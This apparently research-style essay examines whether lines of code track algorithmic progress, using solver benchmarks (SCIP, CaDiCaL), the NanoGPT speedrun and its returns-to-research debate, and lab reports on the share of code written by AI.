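They describe the two gains as mostly independent. If the gains in compute were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, but the joint gain of 1.57-fold a year comes to only 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined several improvements to the model. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold. Estimates that multiply the gains from separate improvements are therefore likely to be too high.

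The twelvefold gain from data may not apply to large models. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because their capacity is limited, while large ones can learn from almost any text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10 to 1,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. The results also depend on the benchmarks, which are mostly multiple-choice questions in English, so models trained on ordinary web prose score better than those trained on more code or scientific papers.

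Gundlach and colleagues suggest instead that some improvements become more valuable as training budgets grow. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. (Over 11 years, that is a 2.5-fold gain per year, slightly below the 2.8-fold gain they quote alongside it.) When they removed individual improvements from a small modern model, they could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding other improvements from the literature still left the total below 100-fold.

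They then compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. They measured each model's loss, or how badly it predicts text, after subtracting a minimum that no model can get below. If this loss falls in proportion to C^(−α) for the old design and C^(−β) for the new one, where C is training compute, then the old design needs more compute to match the new one by a factor of

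gain = k × C^(β/α − 1)

where C is the new design's compute and k is a constant. If α and β are equal, the gain is the same at every budget. If β is 35% larger than α, every tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by a factor of 10^0.35, or 2.2.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's loss did fall faster. Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, they estimated these gains:

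- Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer: 352
- Rebalancing model size and training text: 3.7
- Everything else they included: 2.6
- Total: 352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The rebalancing, called the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, meant training smaller models on more text for the same compute, and it matters more at larger compute budgets. Together with the Transformer, it accounts for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data might explain part of the difference.

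The extrapolation is a serious weakness. Their largest Transformer had 29 million weights, and they projected the results to budgets at least 10,000 times as large as those they tested, so a small error in the exponents would change the factor of 352 a lot. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The general finding that the benefit depends on scale seems much more reliable than any of the individual factors.

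If it is right, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress means little without a reference method. Suppose developers keep training the same modern design, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, and only increase the budget by a factor of 4.1 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the developers' methods would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the gain stays at a factor of 2, so the rate of progress is zero.

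A proxy based on code would miss some algorithmic progress even if it measured the ideas in the code perfectly. Better training text depends partly on code, since developers write programs to filter web pages, but most of the benefit comes from the text those programs select. Rebalancing model size and the amount of training text mainly required changing those two numbers. And when an existing method becomes more valuable at a larger scale, the measured gain rises even if the code stays the same.

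## Do code size and algorithmic progress move together?

Programs tend to get longer as their algorithms improve, but the few records that allow a comparison don't show the two changing at the same rate. The closest thing to a history of algorithms as code is a collection of programs that researchers have published with their papers since 1960. *Algorithm complexity and implementation LOC*, a February 2026 post on The Shape of Code, covers 893 of them. Their typical length grew by about 15% a year before 1994 and by 2% a year after that.

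### Sixty years of published algorithms

Most of the programs come from *ACM Transactions on Mathematical Software*, a journal published by the main association of computer scientists. The earliest come from its predecessor, the *Collected Algorithms of the ACM*, which also took in more general algorithms. The blogger left out directories of tests, examples and tutorials, and fitted one exponential curve to the programs from before 1 January 1994 and another to the later ones:

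before 1994: lines ∝ e^(0.0004 × days)

from 1994: lines ∝ e^(0.00006 × days)

At 15% a year, length doubles every five years and grows more than a hundredfold over the 34 years from 1960 to 1994. At 2% a year, it takes 35 years to double. Each data point is a different program, so the curves reflect what researchers chose to publish, not how any one program grew.

The blogger offers two explanations for the growth and doesn't choose between them. Algorithms may have become more complicated, or better computers may have let researchers produce more code for the same effort. Only the first would make program length informative about algorithms. Lengths also vary much more after about 2000, which the blogger attributes to some researchers turning to niche algorithms while others kept working on complicated ones. The same ambiguity will affect future data, since language models could lengthen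 programs by helping researchers take on harder problems or by writing wordier code.

If algorithms are getting more complicated, the papers that describe them should be getting longer, and they are. Papers gained about 0.38 pages a year, with no break in 1994. The blogger fitted a straight line to the pages and exponential curves to the code, which makes the two look more different than they are. The line starts at about three pages, so 0.38 pages was a yearly increase of 13% at first, around 2% by 1994 and less than 1.5% today. In percentage terms, the growth of paper length slowed too, only gradually, so the lack of a break is weaker evidence than it seems that whatever slowed the growth of code didn't slow the growth of complexity. Page counts are also an imperfect measure of complexity, since journals are less likely to accept long papers, and authors can cite earlier work for details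 they would once have had to include.

Programming languages account for some of the slowdown in code. Fortran dominated the collection until the early 2000s. The post lists 465 programs in Fortran, 79 in C, 72 in Matlab, 24 in C++, 7 in Python, 4 in R, 3 in Java, 2 in Julia and 1 in MPL. These total 657, so about a quarter of the 893 programs are missing from the list, and the post gives no reason.

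Matlab, Python and R let a programmer work on a whole list or table of numbers in one statement, where older Fortran needs a loop. When a reader raised this, the blogger replied that the three languages make up around 10% of the sample, and that another 63 files use Fortran 90 or 95, which has similar operations. The blogger expects the effect on code size to be large in short programs that contain little except the core algorithm, and small in long ones, which are mostly supporting code.

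However, the shift away from Fortran can't explain most of the slowdown. If every program today were only a third as long as it would have been in older Fortran, that would take about 3.5 percentage points off the yearly growth rate over the 32 years since 1994, but the rate fell by 13 points. The timing is also wrong, since Fortran remained dominant for roughly a decade after the slowdown began. The spread of libraries since the early 1990s may have mattered more, because researchers who call a library for routine work don't need to publish code for it themselves.

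The slower code growth after 1994 isn't evidence that algorithms improved more slowly, because nobody ran the programs to see how much computation they need. For the same reason, the 15% growth before 1994 isn't evidence of fast progress. At 2% a year, code grows by less than half in 19 years, yet Koch and colleagues measured a roughly 50-fold algorithmic gain in mixed-integer solvers over the 19 years to 2020. Those solvers aren't in the journal's collection, but they are mathematical software from the same period.

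### Solver code and solver speed

Solvers allow a better comparison because researchers have timed old and new versions on the same machine. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* attributes progress in this field to decades of small improvements in many components, such as methods for simplifying a problem before solving it, rather than to any single technique. Developers often add a new technique without removing the old ones, so there is good reason to expect a solver's code size and speed to rise together.

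SCIP is an open source solver for mixed-integer and related problems, in development since 2002. Pfetsch (2022, *SCIP*) ran 17 versions on one computer, testing each on 240 standard problems with a limit of one hour per problem. All the versions used the same outside program for the linear-programming steps, so the differences in their results come mostly from SCIP itself. The table shows seven of the versions.

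| Version | Released | A major change since the version above | Speed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | September 2005 | First public version | 1.00 | 65 |
| 1.00 | September 2007 | New types of constraint | 1.32 | 86 |
| 2.0.2 | August 2011 | Nonlinear problems | 1.38 | 82 |
| 4.0.1 | September 2017 | Splitting problems into independent parts | 1.42 | 92 |
| 5.0.1 | May 2018 | Handling of symmetry, a new search method | 2.12 | 113 |
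| 6.0.2 | July 2019 | Benders decomposition, a method for splitting up large problems | 2.12 | 111 |
| 8.0.1 | June 2022 | Restructured nonlinear solving | 2.57 | 116 |

A 2.57-fold gain over almost 17 years is 5.8% a year. The true gain is larger, because version 8.0.1 failed on 124 of the problems, and a problem that neither version can finish in an hour counts as no improvement. If the whole gain came from the 116 problems that version 8.0.1 solved, it would be about sevenfold on those. Even sevenfold is too low, because the hour limit also caps the old version's times.

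Pfetsch gives only one line count, 797,844 lines for SCIP's core in 2022. If the code had grown at the same rate as SCIP's measured speed, the first public version would have had about 310,000 lines, less than three years after the first code went into the repository and with only a handful of contributors. If it had grown at the median rate of 21% a year that Hatton and colleagues found, that version would have had about 33,000 lines. The real figure is probably in between, so the code probably grew faster than the measured speed.

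SCIP's users also benefit from code outside its core. Pfetsch repeated the experiment with SoPlex, the project's own linear-programming solver, pairing each version of SCIP with the SoPlex version from the same period. From version 1.00 to 8.0.1, the combination became 2.27 times as fast, compared with 1.95 times for SCIP alone. The extra 16% or so presumably comes from improvements to SoPlex, which a line count of SCIP's core wouldn't reflect.

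*CaDiCaL 3.0* (Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open source SAT solver CaDiCaL grew from 46,000 lines in version 2.0 to 64,000 in version 3.0, an increase of 39%. On the 400 problems from a 2025 competition, version 2.0 solved 307 and version 3.0 solved 326, or 6% more.

In this case, more code did bring better performance. Some of that code implements several techniques ported from Kissat, a solver that had won every category of the main competition in 2024. But the developers also spent much of their effort making those techniques produce detailed proofs of CaDiCaL's answers that another program can check quickly. Pollitt and colleagues describe this as the main challenge, and a count of solved problems doesn't reflect it. Kissat has fewer features and a simpler kind of proof, and its 2024 version solved 334 of the same problems, eight more than the enlarged CaDiCaL.

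The percentages for CaDiCaL are only roughly comparable. The problems a solver still fails on tend to be the hardest, so solving another 19 of them may take a large improvement in the algorithm. A compute-efficiency gain would be a better measure, but it can't be calculated from the number of problems solved within a time limit.

### A coincidence over twenty years

Someone who wanted to believe in line counts could find an impressive match in the figures so far. At the median rate of 21% a year, code increases 45-fold in 20 years:

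1.21²⁰ ≈ 45

This is close to the 50-fold gain for mixed-integer solvers. But Koch and colleagues found only about a ninefold gain for linear programming over the same 19 years, so the growth of a typical project's code can't be a good measure of both. The next table extends each rate to 20 years, which raises the two algorithmic gains slightly.

| Series | Growth per year | Factor over 20 years |
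|---|---|---|
| Length of published algorithms since 1994 | 2% | 1.5 |
| SCIP's speed on mixed-integer problems | 5.8% | 3 |
| Code, 25th percentile of projects | 8% | 5 |
| Algorithms for linear programming | 12% | 10 |
| Code, median project | 21% | 45 |
| Algorithms for mixed-integer programming | 23% | 61 |
| Code, 75th percentile of projects | 47% | 2,200 |

Even among the middle half of the projects, code growth ranged from 5-fold to 2,200-fold, so almost any plausible rate of algorithmic progress would roughly match the code growth of some group of projects. The median, which seems like the natural choice for comparison, comes from more than two thousand projects of all kinds, whose code has no particular connection to mixed-integer programming.

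The match between code size and algorithmic progress also depends on which measure of progress an analyst uses. Pfetsch cites a 2013 study by Achterberg and Wunderling that found a speedup of about 90 times for CPLEX, a commercial solver, between 1998 and 2012. That is 38% a year, compared with 5.8% for SCIP, another solver for mixed-integer problems. Some of the difference comes from the tests, since the CPLEX study used different problems and a longer time limit. SCIP's developers also started later and could build on earlier work. But Pfetsch, who helps to develop SCIP, thinks that commercial solvers really are pulling ahead.

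### Why growing series correlate

A more careful analyst might collect a line count and a speed for every year and calculate the correlation between them, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. This sounds more rigorous than comparing two totals, but it fails for nearly the same reason. Suppose that code size S grows by a constant factor a each year and performance P by a constant factor b. Then

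S = S₀ × aᵗ and P = P₀ × bᵗ

Taking logarithms and eliminating the time t gives

ln P = constant + (ln b / ln a) × ln S

If code size and algorithmic performance both grow at constant rates above zero, their logarithms plotted against each other form a straight line, so the correlation between the logarithms is exactly 1 whatever the rates are. The correlation between the raw values is usually almost as high. For example, if code grows by 21% a year and algorithms improve by 12% a year, the correlation over 20 years is 0.99.

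Real series are less regular, but the problem remains, as Pfetsch's data on SCIP show. If we assign each of the 17 versions an invented line count that grows by exactly 21% a year between release dates, the logarithm of this count has a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of SCIP's measured speed. Any other constant growth rate would give the same correlation.

Comparing the changes from one version to the next removes most of this effect. If code size tracked speed, the versions that added the most code in percentage terms should also have the largest gains in speed. For the imaginary line count, the correlation between the 16 pairs of changes is −0.3, which chance could easily produce with so few pairs. The apparent relation disappears, as it should for made-up data.

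The imaginary count can't show how SCIP's real code would do on this test, but someone could find out fairly easily because the code is public and its version control system holds every past state. They could count the lines in each of the 17 versions by one rule and compare the changes with Pfetsch's speeds. A positive correlation would be evidence that line counts track algorithmic progress, but it could also arise because developers write more code and make more improvements in years when more of them are at work. In that case, line counts would reflect effort, which they are better suited to measure.

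Comparing different programs at the same date also avoids the problem that code size and algorithmic progress may both simply rise with time. If the two move together, the longer solver should need less computation for the same problems. This would be easy to test with line counts for a dozen SAT solvers from one competition. The comparison between CaDiCaL and Kissat is a single case and probably counts against a link, since the solver with more features solved fewer problems, but Pollitt and colleagues give no line count for Kissat.

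### Three tests of code size

A valid proxy for algorithmic progress would change when algorithms improve, stay the same when they don't, and keep the same relation to progress over time. Code size comes closest to meeting the first condition, but does not meet it well.

Some of the important improvements in SAT solving came with simpler programs, although a solver's code grows when developers improve it by adding techniques, as CaDiCaL's did. For *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran 24 solvers from the past three decades, mostly competition winners, on the same hardware. They describe MiniSat, which first won the competition in 2006, as an attempt at clean code that left out redundant features of other solvers. Fichte and colleagues also report that its developers wanted it to be compact and readable. Kissat, the 2020 winner, had fewer features than its predecessor CaDiCaL.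 According to the project's own description, *CaDiCaL Simplified Satisfiability Solver*, CaDiCaL had become generally faster than the older Lingeling despite lacking some of Lingeling's techniques for simplifying problems.

The 2005 winner, by contrast, combined MiniSat with a separate program that simplified each problem first, and it won by a wide margin. So improvements came with both additions and simplifications, as they did for Stockfish. Fewer features don't always mean fewer lines, and Biere and colleagues didn't count lines. Nobody can count the lines of some old solvers, because their source code is lost. For example, Fichte and colleagues found only a compiled version of siege, which performed best on a modern computer among the old solvers they tested.

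Biere and colleagues point out that they have a stake in their results, since they develop solvers or help to run the competition, and that developers tune new solvers on old competition problems. Neither fact weakens the point about simpler programs very much. Tuning might explain why newer solvers win, but not why some of them could win with fewer features.

Code can grow even when the algorithms haven't improved. SCIP added support for nonlinear problems in version 2.0 and for Benders decomposition in version 6, but neither version solved the 240 standard problems faster than the one before. Of the 16 upgrades Pfetsch tested, three didn't change SCIP's speed and four made it slower. SCIP's core also contains 46,449 assertions, which check that something the programmer believes to be true really is. They help developers find mistakes but don't reduce the computation a problem needs.

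*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10* (Besançon, Bolusani and colleagues, 2025) shows more than 20 readers for different file formats in its diagram of the newest version's components. Version 10 also adds a mode that solves problems exactly, with no rounding errors. This mode is valuable to anyone who needs a mathematically certain answer, but it lacks some of the techniques that make SCIP fast, including its handling of symmetry.

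*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), the release report, says that version 10.0 is a little over 3% faster than version 9.0 overall and 8% faster on the harder problems. It also says that some bug fixes had made version 9.2.4 slower than 9.0. Such fixes may add a few lines of code and slow the program down, but users are still better off with them.

Code size does worst at tracking algorithmic progress consistently over time. The SAT solvers that Biere and colleagues tested improved slightly in most years and much more every three to five years. SCIP's progress was just as uneven. Version 5 alone made it 49% faster, which is more than 40% of its total gain since 2005 on a logarithmic scale.

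The relation between code size and algorithmic progress also depends on the task. Between versions 7.0.3 and 8.0.1, SCIP became 66% faster on nonlinear problems and 11% faster on the 240 mixed-integer problems. Both gains came from the same set of code changes, so no single ratio of lines of code to progress fits both.

An uneven relation is a serious problem for forecasting. In the twelve years to September 2017, SCIP's speed rose by 42%, or 3% a year. An analyst who knew then that the code would keep growing at the same rate, and extrapolated speed from it, would have predicted that SCIP would be about 1.63 times as fast as its first public version by June 2022, but Pfetsch measured 2.57 times.

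## What does the code that trains language models show?

A few hundred lines of Python can define and train a language model. Since 2024, a public record of one such program has included both its code and the time it takes to reach a fixed result. This allows a better test of line counts than the solvers did, because researchers timed every version of the solvers but rarely counted the lines.

### A model in a few hundred lines

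The best-known minimal program for training language models is Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT. It can reproduce GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. About 300 lines define the model and about 300 more train it.

The program splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of identical layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every token take in information from earlier ones, and a feed-forward step processes each token separately. After the last layer, the program calculates a probability for every possible next token. The training loop compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, adjusts each weight slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats.

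All the layers share the same code, so the length of the program has almost nothing to do with the size of the model. If width is how many numbers represent each token, then

weights ≈ 12 × layers × width² + vocabulary × width

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 124 million weights. The largest has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, which gives about 1.56 billion. A nanoGPT user can switch from one to the other by changing three numbers.

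The program is short because PyTorch handles most of the computation, including multiplying the matrices and calculating how to adjust each weight. Karpathy later wrote a version without PyTorch. Willison (2024), in *llm.c*, describes it as just over 1,000 lines of C on top of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its graphics processors. Removing PyTorch made the program longer, although it trains the same model.

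Code written for a single program can also be shorter than library code for the same task. Dong Wang (2026) describes nanochat, a newer program by Karpathy that covers everything from preparing the text to testing the finished model. Its code for training with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process but less precise, is about 150 lines long. The equivalent code in the library torchao is about 2,000 lines long, presumably because it has to work with many other models.

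The code is also tiny compared with everything else that a training run needs or produces. For the smallest GPT-2, the rough sizes are:

- **nanoGPT's code:** 25 kB
- **Learned weights:** 0.5 GB, at four bytes each
- **Libraries:** 2.6 to 3.9 GB, if they are as large as those Zhang and Ali-Eldin measured for other jobs
- **Training text:** 40 GB, for 10 billion tokens of about four characters

### Will the code for general AI be short?

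Some people expect that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, will need little code. John Carmack, the programmer best known for the game Doom, said in a 2022 interview that it would probably take tens of thousands of lines, not millions, so one person could write it. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* asks whether the kind of intelligence we care about could be algorithmically simpler than integer division, but concedes that this can't be literally true. It notes that a Transformer can't divide large integers internally, yet GPT-3 could write stories and working code.

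Existing models give this view some support. The same few hundred lines of code can produce a model that translates, one that writes programs, or one that does both, depending on the training text. If more general abilities also come from training, developers may never need to write separate code for each one.

The usual reply is that short programs depend on decades of work by other people, and Karpathy's nanochat is a good example. His account of the project, *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, reports that about 1,000 lines are now enough to outperform the largest GPT-2. Willison (2026) quotes his cost figures. OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019, using 32 of Google's AI chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour. Karpathy spent about $73, using eight Nvidia H100 processors for three hours.

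That is a 600-fold reduction in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Karpathy attributes part of it to better hardware and libraries, which are not in his 1,000 lines. A dollar bought roughly ten times as much arithmetic in 2024 as in 2019, which leaves about 60-fold, or 1.8-fold a year, to be explained by better algorithms, better training text and software that keeps the processors busier.

The other part of the reply is that most of a model's ability is in its learned weights. The program produces those weights from the training text, and without that text the same code would produce a model that knows nothing. So a defender of the short-code view can't dismiss the weights just because the program produces them. The claim is plausible if it covers only the code that developers have to write, but clearly false if it covers everything a working system needs.

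The length of the code is also weak evidence of how hard AGI will be to build. A program that one person could type in a month might take thousands of researchers decades to find, because they have to try and reject many others first. If Carmack is right about the length, line counts will be a particularly poor guide to how close anyone is to building AGI.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

*Modded-NanoGPT* is the public repository for the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a fixed collection of web text. That loss corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens (e^3.28 ≈ 27). Contributors can change the model and the training method, but not the data or the hardware.

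The 45-minute baseline comes from Karpathy's llm.c, and the contest's code is based on both llm.c and nanoGPT. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records. Each record includes the exact code changes, so anyone can compare the lines changed with the time saved.

| Date | Training time | Speedup since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15 |
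| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes (86 seconds) | 31 |
| June 2026 | 77.34 seconds | 35 |

Yiping Wang (2026) attributes the last step, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, to AI-driven research by a group called Recursive_SI. Four of the 77 earlier records are credited to both a human and an AI agent.

Estimates based on the contest's logs suggest that nearly all the reduction in training time came from doing less arithmetic, with everything else, including busier processors, contributing a factor of only about 1.1. The estimates are rough because an analyst had AI models work out the number of operations, but they indicate that the speedrun mostly measures algorithmic progress in the strict sense.

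The yearly rate is much harder to interpret. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, far above most estimates for language models in general. However, the baseline resembled GPT-2 in design, so contributors could start with ideas that other researchers had published since 2019. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the same gain is only about 1.6-fold a year.

The origins of the ideas support the second reading. An analysis of the 77 records, made with the help of an AI model, sorted them by whether contributors had taken an idea from elsewhere unchanged, adapted it substantially or invented it. The factors multiply to roughly the total:

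| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7 | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0 | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6 | 14% |

Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, a new optimizer (rule for adjusting the weights) called Muon. A third of the later records were inventions. By the same analysis, fairly shallow or moderate changes account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain, so deep ideas directly contributed a factor of only about 1.5. This factor understates Muon's importance, because developers have since used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

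Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the other improvements are unlikely to work at larger scales. The contest also keeps the training text fixed, so it excludes any progress from better data.

### A large gain from somebody else's code

The twelfth record, in November 2024, cut the training time by about 30%, to around five minutes. The main change was to adopt FlexAttention, a new part of PyTorch. In ordinary attention, the program compares each token with all earlier ones, but many of these comparisons are useless, such as those between tokens from unrelated documents. With FlexAttention, a programmer writes a short function that specifies which pairs of tokens to compare, and PyTorch generates graphics processor code that skips blocks where no pair qualifies.

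The contributor mainly had to switch to the new function. PyTorch's developers had written the difficult part, so a line count of the speedrun misses it. Including PyTorch in the count wouldn't help much, because a huge amount of its code has nothing to do with this gain, and most of it existed before the record.

Other changes to the speedrun show how little the number of lines reveals:

- Record 7 upgraded PyTorch to version 2.5.0, which improved the time without a new idea in the training code.
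- Record 18 lowered a limit on the model's output scores from 30 to 15.
- One contributor removed a feed-forward step from the first layer and trained the model for slightly longer to make up for it.
- Another wrote a special routine for multiplying a matrix by its own mirror image. The result is symmetric, so the routine calculates half of it and copies the rest, which halves the arithmetic but takes extra code.
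- The program got noticeably slower when it had 56 adjustable scaling factors instead of 64, probably because of how the processors read memory. Eight unused numbers made it faster.

An AI agent found that one of the program's settings had done nothing for months, though the lines of code for it still counted toward the program's length.

### Speed plotted against lines

An AI forecaster nevertheless used the speedrun's line count to study returns to research. The contest had by then produced 53 improvements and a 23.5-fold gain. The forecaster used lines of code and GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, as proxies for the amount of work people had put in, and plotted performance and its logarithm against each.

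The curves flattened as improvements became smaller and needed more code, and the forecaster inferred that returns to research were diminishing. On this view, automated research would lead to explosive progress only if AI systems became exponentially faster at research than people.

The dispute over this inference turns on a number called r, which comes from Forethought's analysis of whether AI research could speed itself up. Let R be all the research effort so far and A the efficiency of the resulting software. The model assumes that

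A ∝ Rʳ

so each doubling of total effort makes the software 2ʳ times as efficient. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. The next doubling of R takes twice as much work as the last, but the AI systems work 2ʳ times as fast, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2 / 2ʳ = 2^(1−r)

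With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, so progress gradually slows. With r = 1.5, each takes 29% less time, so progress accelerates until something outside the model stops it. The threshold is r = 1, but even below that, the first few doublings could be fast if AI systems began with a large advantage over human researchers. The forecaster later suggested that r above about 0.75 might be enough for very rapid progress.

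Diminishing returns in the everyday sense are therefore compatible with an explosion, which is a problem for one pair of the plots. Suppose r is 2, well above the threshold, and effort rises from 1 to 2, 3 and 4 units. Efficiency rises from 1 to 4, 9 and 16, so the successive gains are 4-fold, 2.25-fold and 1.78-fold. A plot of the logarithm of efficiency against effort flattens as effort rises, as the forecaster's did. To estimate r, an analyst has to plot the logarithm of effort too, which makes the model's curve a straight line with slope r.

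The plots of plain performance are somewhat more informative, since under this model they bend upward if r is above 1 and downward if it is below 1. But this test works only if the horizontal axis includes all the effort that led to each result, and program length leaves out the research behind imported ideas. Program length also falls when a contributor deletes code, while total effort can only rise.

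Critics also objected that the speedrun might be approaching a limit. Any algorithm needs some minimum amount of computation, and a small, fixed task should reach that minimum sooner than AI research as a whole. If so, the curve would flatten even if returns were high elsewhere. The forecaster replied that the improvements had changed almost every part of the model and that two more had just appeared. Later records support this reply, since the training time fell by another third by June 2026. But they don't justify the inference about r, because the absence of a limit doesn't make line counts a good measure of effort.

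One critic applied the same model to OpenAI and got the opposite answer. By this estimate, OpenAI's staff had grown 2.3-fold a year since January 2023 and its computing power for experiments 3.7-fold, while algorithms had improved tenfold a year. If growth in staff approximates growth in total effort, and only staff matter, then

r = ln 10 / ln 2.3 ≈ 2.8

If only computing power matters, r is ln 10 / ln 3.7, or about 1.8. Both estimates are well above 1, but they depend heavily on the tenfold figure. If the yearly gain is twofold, the low end of Ho's range, the same formulas give 0.8 and 0.5. A company's staff also includes people in sales and marketing. The critic also warned that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back AI researchers no matter how many there were.

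*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain and recommends targeted experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers some earlier analyses too conservative.

### Hours and dollars instead of lines

The most direct objection to the plots is that lines of code are a poor proxy for researchers' time. A study published in July 2026 tried to measure that time by interviewing two of the most active contributors, who estimated how long they had spent on six records. The last column is calculated from their answers.

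| Record | Where the time went | Hours | Gain | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Mostly exploring ideas that failed | 25 | 0.7% | 36 |
| 38 | Tuning a method from a paper | 16 | 0.3% | 53 |
| 43 | Tuning after a one-line change | 5 | 1.3% | 4 |
| 46 | Reading papers and running experiments | 40 | 2.0% | 20 |
| 53 | Reformulating an old idea and tuning it | 28 | 2.4% | 12 |
| 58 | Trying about 30 ideas, of which one worked | 28 | 3.1% | 9 |

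These contributors spent very little of this time writing code that survived, so a line count would miss most of their work. Record 46 took eight times as long as record 43, but both were fairly small patches. The final program contains no code from the failed ideas behind record 58.

For the other records, the study used an AI model to estimate the hours from the code changes and the discussion around them. For the six records with interviews, the model's estimates were about 37% too low in total, so the study scaled up the rest to match. This corrects the average but not the individual errors. The model estimated about 7 hours for record 46 instead of 40, because its estimates still depended partly on the amount and kind of code. The dollar figures therefore still share some of the weakness of line counts.

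With these corrections, contributors spent about 1,650 hours in total, or roughly $250,000 at $150 an hour. Each 1% improvement cost around $200 before about record 19 and about $2,500, or 16 hours of work, afterward. The early gains were cheap mainly because other researchers had already done the expensive work.

Returns seemed to diminish when plotted against lines of code. Surprisingly, though, the next 1% improvement took about as many hours at the end of this later period as at the beginning, even as the training time fell from about three minutes to one and a half. The contributors plausibly explained that good ideas became harder to find, but that they also got better at finding and testing them.

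The cost per 1% can be turned into a rough estimate of r, which is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more total effort. After $250,000 of effort, another 1% is $2,500, which buys a 1% improvement:

r ≈ 1% / 1% = 1

This estimate equals the threshold exactly, but only by coincidence, and it is very fragile. If the study undercounts all hours by the same factor, r doesn't change. But if the total leaves out earlier work, r is too low. Suppose the published research that contributors drew on was worth another $1 million to the speedrun. Then 1% of all effort would be $12,500, enough for an improvement of about 5%, and r would be 5. Even within the contest, one of the two contributors reported about 500 hours of thinking and discussion that the interview figures exclude, equal to nearly a third of the study's total.

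So better accounting of effort doesn't yet show which side of the threshold AI research is on. But unlike a line count, it does give a stable local price for an improvement, which is useful for comparing people with AI agents. The same study started several AI models from a March 2026 record and gave each up to $10,000 for computing and model use. After the researchers retested the results to remove lucky runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had improved the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. At the human price, those gains were worth roughly $3,300 and $2,300.

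GPT-5.5 wrote around 650 versions of the program to get its 1% improvement, and most of them combined the same few settings in different ways. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a separate track of the contest, where participants mainly change the optimizer and its settings to reduce the number of training steps. The company's AI agents made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 processor-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. At $3 an hour, about what Karpathy paid per processor, the computing would have cost $42,000, though Prime Intellect says it used machines that were otherwise idle.

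## What does the surge in AI-written code say about the pace of AI research?

AI coding tools are probably speeding up AI research, but by much less than code output has grown. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Even on fairly generous assumptions about the value of the extra code, this implies that the company's research as a whole is less than twice as fast as before.

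### What the laboratories report

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging (accepting into its shared codebase) in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and other tools generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

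Estimates of the share of code written by AI depend heavily on which code is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim of 90% by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines, but probably closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including single-use scripts.

According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the share of OpenAI's code its models authored or co-authored was similar to Anthropic's. "Co-authored" could mean anything from writing most of a file to suggesting one line.

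Outsiders can only check public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. By the end of the period, 17% of their pull requests showed traces of AI use. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer proposes for merging, usually so that someone else can review it first. The true share is higher, since many developers use AI without leaving a trace. The 17% figure doesn't contradict what Anthropic reports about its own lines of code, because it measures pull requests in public projects.

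AI can write a high share of the code without the total growing. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day before adopting Claude might still merge 100, with Claude writing 80 of them. At Anthropic, output rose eightfold, so the same engineer would merge 800 lines a day, at least 640 (80%) of them from Claude. Up to 160 lines would come from other sources, which is more than the engineer used to write alone. Automatically generated code and gaps in the tracing probably explain most of this.

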